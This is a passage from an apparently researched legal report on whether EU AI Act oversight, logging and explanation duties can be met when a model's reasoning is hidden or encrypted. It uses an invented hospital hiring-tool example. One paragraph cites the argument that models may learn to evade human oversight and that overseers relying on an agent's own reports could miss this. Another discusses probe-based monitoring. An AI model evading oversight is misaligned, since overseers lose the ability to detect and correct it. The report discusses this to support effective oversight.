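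Article 26 requires the hospital to use the tool according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the tool and, if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Raw reasoning on a developer's servers is not under the hospital's control, so the hospital has no duty to keep it.

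Article 26 does not require the hospital to obtain the chain of thought either, but it does require the hospital to give its overseer the "necessary support". A hospital would have trouble meeting that duty if it bought a tool its staff could not sensibly check. The Digital Omnibus relaxed a related rule, Article 4, under which providers and deployers must now support their staff's general knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement that overseers be competent remains.

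### The strict reading

On the strict reading, nobody can interpret an output correctly or judge when to override it without seeing the reasoning behind it, so a high-risk system that hides its reasoning from the overseer would breach Articles 13 and 14.

The hospital example shows why this is attractive. An overseer who saw only the answer might assume the certificate put the applicant in the second group, notice that the advertisement accepts people willing to renew, and move the applicant to the first group. That would correct one result by luck, but other applicants with career breaks and valid certificates would stay in the second group, and the overseer would not know why. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret outputs "correctly", which this overseer could not do.

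The recitals, which explain the law's purpose but do not create duties by themselves, provide some support. Recital 72 presents the transparency rules as a response to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems, and says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works. Recital 73 says it is essential, as appropriate, that systems include mechanisms to "guide and inform" overseers when they decide whether, when and how to intervene. The answer alone gives an overseer little guidance for that decision.

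*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) argues that oversight requires enough transparency to give overseers something substantive to review, though it notes that people often oversee algorithms poorly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that overseers who only react to what an agent has done face structural limits. It argues that developers should design agents for "inspectability", which it links to the duty to enable monitoring, and for "articulability", which it links to the correct interpretation of outputs.

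These arguments support requiring systems that people can interpret. They support a duty to show raw reasoning only if no other information would make correct interpretation possible. That condition is hard to defend for the Act as a whole, because many high-risk systems, such as a credit-scoring model that multiplies a few dozen figures by fixed weights, have no chain of thought. If correct interpretation always required written reasoning, such a model could never comply, however simple it was.

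A narrower version of the strict reading avoids this difficulty. It holds that where a chain of thought exists and would help the overseer, it is one of the "interpretation tools and methods available", so the provider should supply it. This argument depends largely on what "available" means. The model has written the text, which makes it available in one sense, but a software company cannot obtain it if its supplier refuses to release it. The phrase also follows "for example" and describes what overseers may use to interpret an output. It does not clearly require providers to supply every tool that exists.

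### The functional reading

On the functional reading, the law requires providers to supply usable information and a real power to intervene, by any suitable means. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 14 as a "functional, relatively non-prescriptive standard". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* similarly argues that the article requires a human to be able to override, but not to be present.

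The law's wording suggests that it does not make any one kind of record compulsory. Transparency must be "sufficient" and of an "appropriate" degree, and the five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". These qualifications can also require more of the provider, since oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy. An agent that acts alone may call for much more information than a tool that makes suggestions.

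The breadth of the Act supports the same reading. The list of technologies that the Digital Omnibus added for the bodies that assess high-risk systems ranges from rule-based expert systems to generative AI and agents, and Articles 13 and 14 have to work for all of them. When the legislators wanted a specific safeguard, they wrote it into the law. For remote biometric identification, a sensitive use, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, but the legislators did not add a requirement that the system explain the match.

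Earlier versions of the law set stricter requirements. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which Griesel and Matschak (2025) analyse in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, required overseers to be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final law requires them to "properly understand" the "relevant" ones. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers use all technical means available, in line with the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable. This would have been a strong basis for demanding the chain of thought, but negotiators dropped it.

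Article 14 also treats oversight as one safeguard among several. It matters particularly where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the overseer as a check on the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate, and warns that oversight can easily fail. On this view, the software company should discover through its own testing that the tool marks down people with career breaks, and the hospital's overseer should catch problems the tests missed.

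Providers may reduce a functional standard to a list of features. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks. It lists seven for human oversight, including manual override, the ability to supervise and intervene, and tamper-evident logs of the system's actions and decisions. None of the seven involves reading a model's reasoning. More worryingly, they check only whether a feature or procedure exists, not how well overseers perform. The hiring tool could pass all seven while its overseers kept blaming the certificate. The paper does not present its list as exhaustive, and a regulator should not treat it that way.

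A more demanding functional test would be whether overseers can actually tell good results from bad ones. The software company might meet it without the chain of thought, for instance by having the tool automatically rerun each application with one detail changed at a time. If removing the fifteen-month gap moved the applicant to the first group, the overseer would learn that the gap had decided the result. This would work even if the chain of thought never mentioned the gap, so in this respect it could be better than reading the chain of thought.

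Such methods have their own weaknesses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would need $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years. But if the bank's model is complicated, she may still be refused when she is 34, or if she saves more than the suggested amount. The explanation was accurate for the two cases it compared, her application with $4,000 and the same application with $14,000, but the conclusion she reasonably drew from it was false.

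To remedy this, Günther and colleagues propose that the provider attach an "explanation card" stating what the reader may conclude. On one of their cards, based on German credit data, an applicant reads that the advice to build up savings remains valid only as long as she does not open a checking account, and that changing jobs might alter the decision. They argue that such cards could help providers comply with parts of the AI Act. But they developed the cards for models that work on tables of figures, and such guarantees are much harder to establish for a language model that reads CVs. A provider that withholds the reasoning and offers counterfactuals instead would need to show that the counterfactuals are reliable for its own system.

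The functional reading fits the text better, so hiding raw reasoning from an overseer does not by itself breach Article 14. But the article requires that overseers can interpret outputs "correctly" and that oversight is effective. In the hospital example, neither the answer alone nor the vague summary would meet these requirements unless the software company added something that revealed the gap.

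### Guidelines and standards

Official guidance could settle much of this disagreement, but most of it does not exist yet. The European Commission has yet to issue the guidelines that the amended Act requires on the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and on Articles 25 and 26. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* are already available, but they cover Article 50, which deals with matters such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and do not explain what Article 13 requires.

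The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and consulted the public on them until 23 June 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, under the draft, putting a person between a system and the decision does not take the system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in practice overturn the output. This point concerns classification, not the content of oversight, but it suggests that the Commission will look at what overseers can actually do, which is the central idea of the functional reading.

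National authorities can offer their own advice in the meantime. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 as adopted in 2024. The article has not changed since, so the guideline is still current, but it cannot bind courts or authorities in other countries.

Technical standards would carry more weight. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still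 in development.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a standard on these subjects must address the possibility that a model has learned to evade oversight from the many examples in its training data of people, organisations and AI systems doing so. An overseer who knows only what such an agent reports would have difficulty detecting the evasion. The paper also interprets Article 14 as requiring a decision about how much human oversight each action needs, and finds that no existing technology for controlling agents while they run can make that decision.

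On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even a finished standard may leave room for disagreement. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, identifies the Act's broad scope as a central difficulty, because the same provisions have to cover very different technologies and uses.

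### When the duties begin

None of the four articles applies yet. A company that hides reasoning from overseers today may be preparing a future breach of the AI Act's oversight rules, but it is not committing one. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
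| AI in regulated products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities, even if already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the exception for existing systems, if the software company puts its hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and does not change the design, it can keep selling it to new customers without meeting the oversight requirements. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one might well count as a significant change, but the regulation does not address that case. If the hospital is a public authority, the tool must comply by August 2030 regardless.

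The requirements may be reduced for AI in regulated products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, which include the three provider articles discussed here, but it must not reduce the overall level of protection. The amending law also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

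### Oversight duties in two other laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, although the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions, to ensure that people supervise it. They must also have a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the data used to train it.

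The Korean duty to explain the main criteria comes closer to covering the content of a model's reasoning than anything in Article 13. If gaps in employment were one of the hiring tool's main criteria, the supplier would have to be able to say so. It would not have to hand over the chain of thought, but it would need a way to find out what the criteria were. Nobody chooses a language model's criteria in advance, so the supplier would have to test the model, read its reasoning, or both.

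The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive protects these overseers from dismissal for overriding decisions, a protection the AI Act does not give its overseers. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

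The directive requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters an automated system takes into account and their relative importance. This is straightforward for a system that gives each parameter a fixed weight. But a language model's chain of thought might mention a late delivery and a customer's complaint without indicating how much each one counted, so a platform could publish all of the reasoning and still not provide the information the law requires.

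## Can a company meet these duties with a model whose reasoning it cannot read?

In the hospital example, the software company must make its hiring tool open to human oversight, even though it rents the model that judges applicants and the model's developer keeps the raw reasoning. Suppose the tool scores each applicant out of 100, ranks them and puts everyone with at least 60 points in the first group. For each application, the developer returns a score, a reasoning summary and a block of encrypted reasoning. These details, and all later figures about the tool, are invented.

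### Who is responsible for the tool

Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under point 4(a) of Annex III. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the Act separately regulates the rented model and the tool built on it. The software company is the tool's provider, so it keeps all of its duties even if it cannot see how the model reasons.

The hospital is normally the deployer, but it could also become the provider. Under *Article 25*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, this happens if the hospital puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or uses a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, for a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. But the original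 provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. A hospital that used a chatbot sold on such terms to rank applicants would take on all the provider's duties without a right to this help.

### What the model developer must hand over

Model developers must already provide documentation to companies that build on their models. Under Article 53(1)(b), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this documentation must give the companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters and licence, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs,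 the technical means of integrating it into other systems, and information about its training data. The list does not mention a chain of thought or a reasoning summary.

The software company can ask for more than this minimum, because the documentation must also enable it to comply with its own duties. To describe the summaries correctly to the hospital, it needs to know that a second model writes them and what they tend to leave out. But the documentation describes the model in general, so it cannot contain the reasoning about a later applicant. Article 53(1)(b) also expressly protects trade secrets, so it gives the software company no right to raw reasoning.

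Article 25(4) is a better basis for such a request. It requires the software company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that will enable the company to comply fully. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of what a third party may supply, so the provision plainly covers the rented model. Like the other duties for hiring tools, it applies from December 2027. Raw reasoning could count as information or technical access, but the article does not mention it, and the company would have to show that it was necessary.

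Schnurr (2026) gives the fullest account of what "necessary" means in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. On his reading, a supplier must meet a request only if the information is necessary for a specific obligation, and may decline broad or speculative requests. At a minimum, it must supply what is relevant to compliance and what the provider cannot reasonably obtain on its own. He suggests that a provider may ask for more when the supplier's product has more influence on the system's risks. The hiring tool relies on the model for nearly all its judgments, so the software company would have a strong case for asking for more.

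A demand for the model's reasoning about every applicant would still be hard to justify if the company could learn enough from tests, but a request limited to one applicant would be easier to defend after a credible complaint of discrimination. Under Article 20, a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk, including to fundamental rights, must immediately investigate the causes. The raw reasoning may be the most direct evidence available for that investigation.

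Schnurr does not work out what suppliers should share for transparency and human oversight, and leaves that for later work. His paper is part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Microsoft, which sells access to models, but he alone is responsible for its conclusions.

Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, which requires agreements with suppliers. Paragraph 3 is about product manufacturers and requires nobody to share information, so the cross-reference may be a drafting mistake. Recital 88, as Schnurr notes, does say that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. A developer could rely on that recital and on general trade-secret law, but would find it difficult to base a blanket refusal to share information on Article 25 itself. The reasoning about one payroll applicant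 would also be of little use to a competitor, who would need such text in bulk to train a model.

A developer may be able to avoid the duty entirely. Schnurr argues that the duty should apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that suppliers should be free to exclude high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier could not rely on such an exclusion if it had marketed its model for hiring or had knowingly accepted that use under an existing contract. Many companies also rent models through a cloud service. The software company's contract would then be with the cloud service, which may not have the raw reasoning either, and Article 25(4) specifies little about what the cloud service can demand from the model developer.

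### What the compliance file can contain

Before selling the tool, the software company must draw up technical documentation showing that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, then keep it available to authorities for ten years. Most of the required content does not depend on the model's raw reasoning.

| Item | What the company can supply without raw reasoning | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
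| Instructions for use | Scoring criteria, error rates, known weaknesses, an accurate description of the summaries | Examples of what the model writes about applicants |
| Testing | Error rates for different groups, effects of changing one detail, stress tests | Problems that only the reasoning would have suggested testing for |
| Interpretation aids | Passages cited for each score, results of reruns | What the model considered in a particular case |
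| Oversight measures | Warnings about unstable scores, override and stop functions | Warnings triggered by something in the reasoning |
| Logs | Application, model version, score, tool calls, recruiter's decision | A readable record of the reasoning |

The instructions for use can state the criteria that the company gave the model, such as 40 points for payroll experience and 20 for a valid certificate. The hospital then knows which criteria the model should apply, but has no proof that it applies only those. It may need more information because public bodies and private providers of public services must assess a hiring tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a compilation of the Act's text. The assessment must cover the risks to specific groups, taking into account the information the provider has given.

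The software company can find many of these risks by altering applications. Suppose it takes 1,000 test applications and copies each one, adding only a fifteen-month gap in employment. Since a language model may score the same text differently each time, the company first submits every original twice. Between the two submissions, 20 applications move to a higher group and 20 to a lower one. When it submits the altered copies, 190 land in a lower group than their originals and 10 in a higher one. The gap clearly lowers applicants' placement, and the company has established this without reading any of the model's reasoning.

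Error rates can also reveal the same problem. Suppose experienced recruiters read a set of applications and judge that 500 belong in the first group. The tool wrongly puts 62 of these in the second group, an error rate of about 12%. But it makes this mistake with 30 of the 100 applicants who have a gap (30%) and only 32 of the 400 who do not (8%). A company that published only the overall rate would hide this difference. If the recruiters also dislike gaps, their judgements will make the tool look fairer than it is.

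Tests on made-up applications also have a legal advantage. The European Union's amending law allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as health data, to detect bias, but only when other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. The company can write its own test applications to check how the tool treats a gap caused by illness, without collecting anyone's medical history.

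Buscemi and colleagues list further checks that need no access to reasoning. Stress tests expose the tool to extreme or unusual cases, and drift detection looks for changes in the data the tool receives after launch. Calibration compares the tool's stated confidence with how often it is right. About nine in ten results reported with 90% confidence should be correct. The company could also run each application ten times and warn the overseer when its group keeps changing. The company needs to repeat all these tests when the developer changes the model, so the supplier agreement should require notice of updates.

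The tool can help the overseer interpret a score by quoting the passages of the application that support it, and ordinary software can check that the quotations are accurate. The overseer could then notice, for example, that the model had misread the date on a certificate. But an accurate quotation does not prove that the passage determined the score.

### Investigating a single complaint

The hardest case for the software company is when the applicant with the fifteen-month gap complains and the hospital asks what happened. The log shows that she scored 57 points, and according to the summary, the model looked at her work history. The company can rerun her application 20 times as submitted and 20 times with the gap filled in. If she lands in the second group 17 times with the gap and only 3 times without it, that is good evidence that the gap harmed her chances.

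However, a rerun does not show the company what the model considered when it first scored her, including whether it speculated about parental leave. The company can only test the explanations it thinks of. It might test her certificate, address and former employer before the gap, which the raw reasoning would have pointed to immediately. Reruns also require the original model version, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time the complaint arrives.

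A company can face this problem even if its model has no hidden chain of thought. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a system that checked 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud with 98.46% accuracy. When auditors asked why the system had denied one transaction, the firm could not give an explanation that met the required standard, even though it had installed two common tools for estimating how much each input contributed to a result. By Pathak's own measure, 23% of the system's decisions lacked an adequate explanation on the day of the audit, as did 62% of those in the highest-risk category.

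This is one case, told by a researcher who is proposing his own measure, and he wrongly says that the Act has required explanations of individual decisions on demand since August 2026. Still, the case suggests that having explanation tools is not enough, and that a company should regularly check whether it can explain past results. For the hiring tool, the company could pick a few old applications every month and try to explain their scores.

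Whether the reruns satisfy the Act depends on how clear their results are. A drop from 17 out of 20 to 3 out of 20 would probably let the hospital interpret the score and the software company identify the cause. If every change the company tried made only a small difference, the company would have no explanation to offer and would need the raw reasoning, which might not contain the answer either.

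### Encrypted reasoning and summaries as logs

The software company holds an encrypted copy of the reasoning and might hope that storing it satisfies the logging duty. briitoeknee (2026) takes the opposite view in a newsletter article, *The Encrypted Reasoning Problem*, arguing that nobody can document reasoning they cannot see, or govern it without documenting it. The article argues that encrypted reasoning is worse than an ordinary system that gives no explanation, and predicts that companies using it for high-risk purposes will have to leave the European market, change models or face enforcement. The enforcement date it gives, August 2026, has since moved.

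The article goes too far in treating visible reasoning as the only route to compliance, since much of the compliance file can rest on tests. It also wrongly assumes that a company can always verify the model's logic by reading the chain of thought. But it is right that an unreadable record is of little use to an auditor. The company needs a record of the reasoning only if Article 12 requires one, and in that case an encrypted copy that nobody at the company or the hospital can read is not enough.

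The company should probably keep the encrypted text anyway. Under Article 19, providers have the same duty as deployers to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. The company can store, copy and delete the text but cannot read it, so it is unclear whether the text counts as under its control. An authority that demanded the logs under Article 21 would receive an unreadable string and have to take it to the developer. Schnurr notes that companies renting a model through a developer interface typically have no access to logs on the supplier's side. He proposes that suppliers state whether they keep such logs, and share the relevant ones when a provider suspects a risk.

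A summary is more useful because people can read it. Article 12 sets no standard of completeness, so a summary can form part of a log, provided the company labels it as the work of a second model. But a summary leaves out details, so it is weak evidence that something did not happen. If every summary referred to employment gaps as "work history", the company could search thousands of entries for the word "gap", find none and wrongly conclude that gaps played no part.

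### Actions the customer cannot see

Some models take actions while they reason. When the hiring model looks up an applicant in the hospital's staff database, the request passes through the software company's program, so the company can record the request and the result even though it cannot read the reasoning that led to the request.

When a tool runs on the developer's servers, the company sees only what the developer reports. Suppose the model searches the web for the applicant's name during its reasoning and finds a page about her new baby. If the company's log omits the search, it doesn't show when irrelevant and sensitive information entered the process. Article 12 may not require a record of every thought, but a search is an event in the ordinary sense, and this one could lead to discrimination. A company that allowed such searches without recording them would struggle to defend its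 log. Schnurr adds that the firm running the search engine may not know that a high-risk system is using it, so the company cannot count on a written agreement with that firm.

The safest approach is to run every tool through the company's own software and switch off the developer's tools unless the developer reports each use in full. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the provider's basic task as listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The company can make this list without seeing the model's raw reasoning. But the paper concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act.

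Recruitment agents may also schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. A record made afterwards comes too late for these actions, so the tool should hold each email until a member of staff approves it. For that approval to be more than a formality, the person needs grounds for judging the rejection, such as the cited passages and a warning if the score was unstable.

### Alternatives and their costs

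A company that finds these limits unacceptable can change the model, the contract or the task.

| Option | Would it show what the model wrote about one applicant? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Yes | Running or hosting the model, possibly weaker results, less documentation |
| Contract for access on request | Yes, if the developer agrees and can still decrypt the text | Negotiation, delay, dependence on the developer |
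| Separately generated rationale | No | Risk of a convincing but wrong explanation |
| No such model for ranking | There would be no such text | More staff time, or less ability to judge free text |

With an open-weight model, the company can store all the reasoning and keep the same version for as long as it likes, so it could investigate a complaint a year later. It has to pay for the computers or a hosting service, and the model may judge applications less well than the best closed models. The company may also get less help from the developer. Article 53(2) exempts developers of free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risks. Article 25(4) covers general-purpose models under open licences, but a company that simply downloads one has no contract with its developer, and on Schnurr's reading the developer would then owe it nothing. If the company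 trains the model further on its own data, it may become the provider of the modified model.

A hospital that has the model's reasoning may still not read it. If the model writes 2,000 words about each of 400 applicants, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 53 hours to read it all. Reading the applications themselves, at six minutes each, would take 40 hours. The hospital would therefore use the reasoning for complaints, random checks and doubtful cases, or have another model search it for warning signs.

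A contract for access on request would fit this occasional use. The developer would still hide the reasoning by default but would decrypt it when the company needed to investigate a complaint. The contract would need to specify which cases qualify, how quickly the developer must respond, how long it can decrypt old text and who may read the result. If the developer was worried about its trade secrets, a trusted third party could read the text and report whether it mentioned the gap. Schnurr thinks contracts could provide for such an arrangement, although Article 25(4) does not by itself create one. The main obstacle is that a small software company may lack the bargaining power to get special terms from a developer with thousands of customers.

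El Bairi and Hodgkin suggest another kind of contract in *Making AI Accountable*. The developer would train probes, which detect particular concepts in a model's internal activity, and give the customer only their signals. For the hiring tool, a probe might detect that the model was representing an applicant's family status. The customer would keep testing the probes, and the developer would breach the contract if their accuracy fell below an agreed level. In principle, this could catch reasoning that the model never wrote down. But the proposal comes from a web forum reply by people promoting their own monitoring system, and their evidence is a hackathon demonstration. El Bairi and Hodgkin also expect companies with high-risk systems to favour open models if closed ones stay impossible to monitor, which would put commercial pressure on closed developers.

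The cheapest option is a separately generated rationale, in which the same model or another one explains each score in terms of the published criteria. The overseer gets a clear text and can check its factual claims against the application. But the model writes the rationale after the score is decided, so it may cite the certificate when the gap was decisive. The company would have to state in the instructions for use that the rationale does not record how the model arrived at the score.

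Finally, the company could keep the model out of the ranking. Hospital staff could read all 400 applications, though this would take time and introduce their own biases. Alternatively, the model could extract only specific facts, such as years of payroll experience and the certificate's expiry date, and a published formula could turn them into a score. The overseer could check each fact against the application, and the fifteen-month gap would not directly affect the score unless someone included it in the formula. The tool would be worse at recognizing unusual but relevant experience, but that is probably acceptable for a payroll job with clear requirements. The company would need the developer's help only when the model had extracted a fact wrongly and nobody could tell why.

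## What must people affected by a decision be told?

The applicant with the fifteen-month gap will probably never see the hiring tool, its instructions or its log. If the hospital turns her down, she depends on what the law requires it to tell her. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but she may not be able to use it until December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already lets her request the data an organisation holds about her and, if the decision was automated, an explanation of it. Neither law mentions a chain of thought, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain.

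### Finding out that AI was involved

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must make clear that the other party is artificial. It does not have to explain how the system reaches its answers.

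The applicant may not be entitled to this notice. The guidelines exclude systems that support decisions in the background, where a person sees the output but cannot interact with the system. If a recruiter reads the tool's ranking and then personally writes to the applicant, the applicant has not interacted with AI. The applicant would be entitled to a notice if the tool interviewed her by chat or sent her a rejection email that nobody had properly reviewed.

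Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The guidelines treat reasoning and chain of thought as intermediate steps that need no mark. The law firm DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) interprets this exemption as covering only steps that no human is meant to see, so a provider that displays the reasoning might still have to mark it. The mark would only show that a machine wrote the text, and Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose reasoning.

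Article 26(11) fits the applicant's situation better. It requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III is used to make, or help make, decisions about them. The hospital would have to tell her about the hiring tool even if she never interacted with it. But the Digital Omnibus postponed this duty, along with other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

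Article 86 lets an affected person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must have based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not have to prove discrimination before she asks. A job rejection would probably be significant enough.

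The right does not cover every high-risk system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the exception for safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 86 also does not cover medical devices that are high-risk only under the product rules in Annex I. EU or national law can restrict the right further.

The deployer must explain the role the system played in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", which the Act does not define. In the hospital example, the system's role would include the applicant's score of 57, the threshold of 60 and the fact that recruiters interviewed only people in the first group. The main elements would have to include the reason for her low score, because the score was why she got no interview. The article requires an explanation of the hospital's decision, so it does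 not entitle her to the model's chain of thought. But a hospital that cannot find out why she scored 57 will struggle to give her an honest explanation.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should go further and cover the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs it used, and how these led to the outcome. BEUC says explanations should also help people discover breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. This would make the right much more useful, but the phrase "main elements of the decision" is hard to read as requiring a report on the system's testing or oversight. BEUC also asks for guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would promptly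 give reasons when they refuse a request.

It is unclear whether the right already applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which reproduces the law from before the 2026 amendments, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so an applicant could argue that she has the right today. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. The hospital could reply that its tool does not yet count as high-risk, which is probably the better argument.

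Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only where no other EU law already does. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adding this right is of questionable value if the GDPR already contains one. Article 86 is mainly useful for decisions in which a person plays a real part, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not cover those.

### When a score is a decision

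Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

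The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, concerned a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

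The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract.

The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. It considered the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. The CJEU added that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. Under that reading, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because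 it generally lacked the information.

The judgment matters for the hiring tool because the hospital could otherwise claim that a recruiter makes every decision. If the tool puts 300 applicants in the second group and recruiters interview only four of them, the hospital is drawing strongly on the scores, and Article 22 probably applies even though a recruiter signs every rejection. If recruiters read all 300 applications and moved 90 people to the first group, the hospital could more credibly say that people decided. The applicant would then have to rely on Article 86.

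Whether the hospital or the software company owes the applicant an explanation depends on how they divide the work. A company that scores applicants only on the hospital's instructions is a processor, which means it handles data on behalf of the hospital, the controller, and the hospital must give the explanation. If the company runs its own scoring service and sells the results to many employers, its position is much like SCHUFA's, and it may have to give the explanation itself.

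### What an explanation must contain

For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) reviews the dispute. Some scholars found the right in the requirement to give meaningful information about the logic involved. Others pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, and concluded that people were entitled to know only how a system works in general.

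The CJEU settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that there is a right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

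In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain how it had reached her score. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. When CK tried to enforce the judgment, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough.

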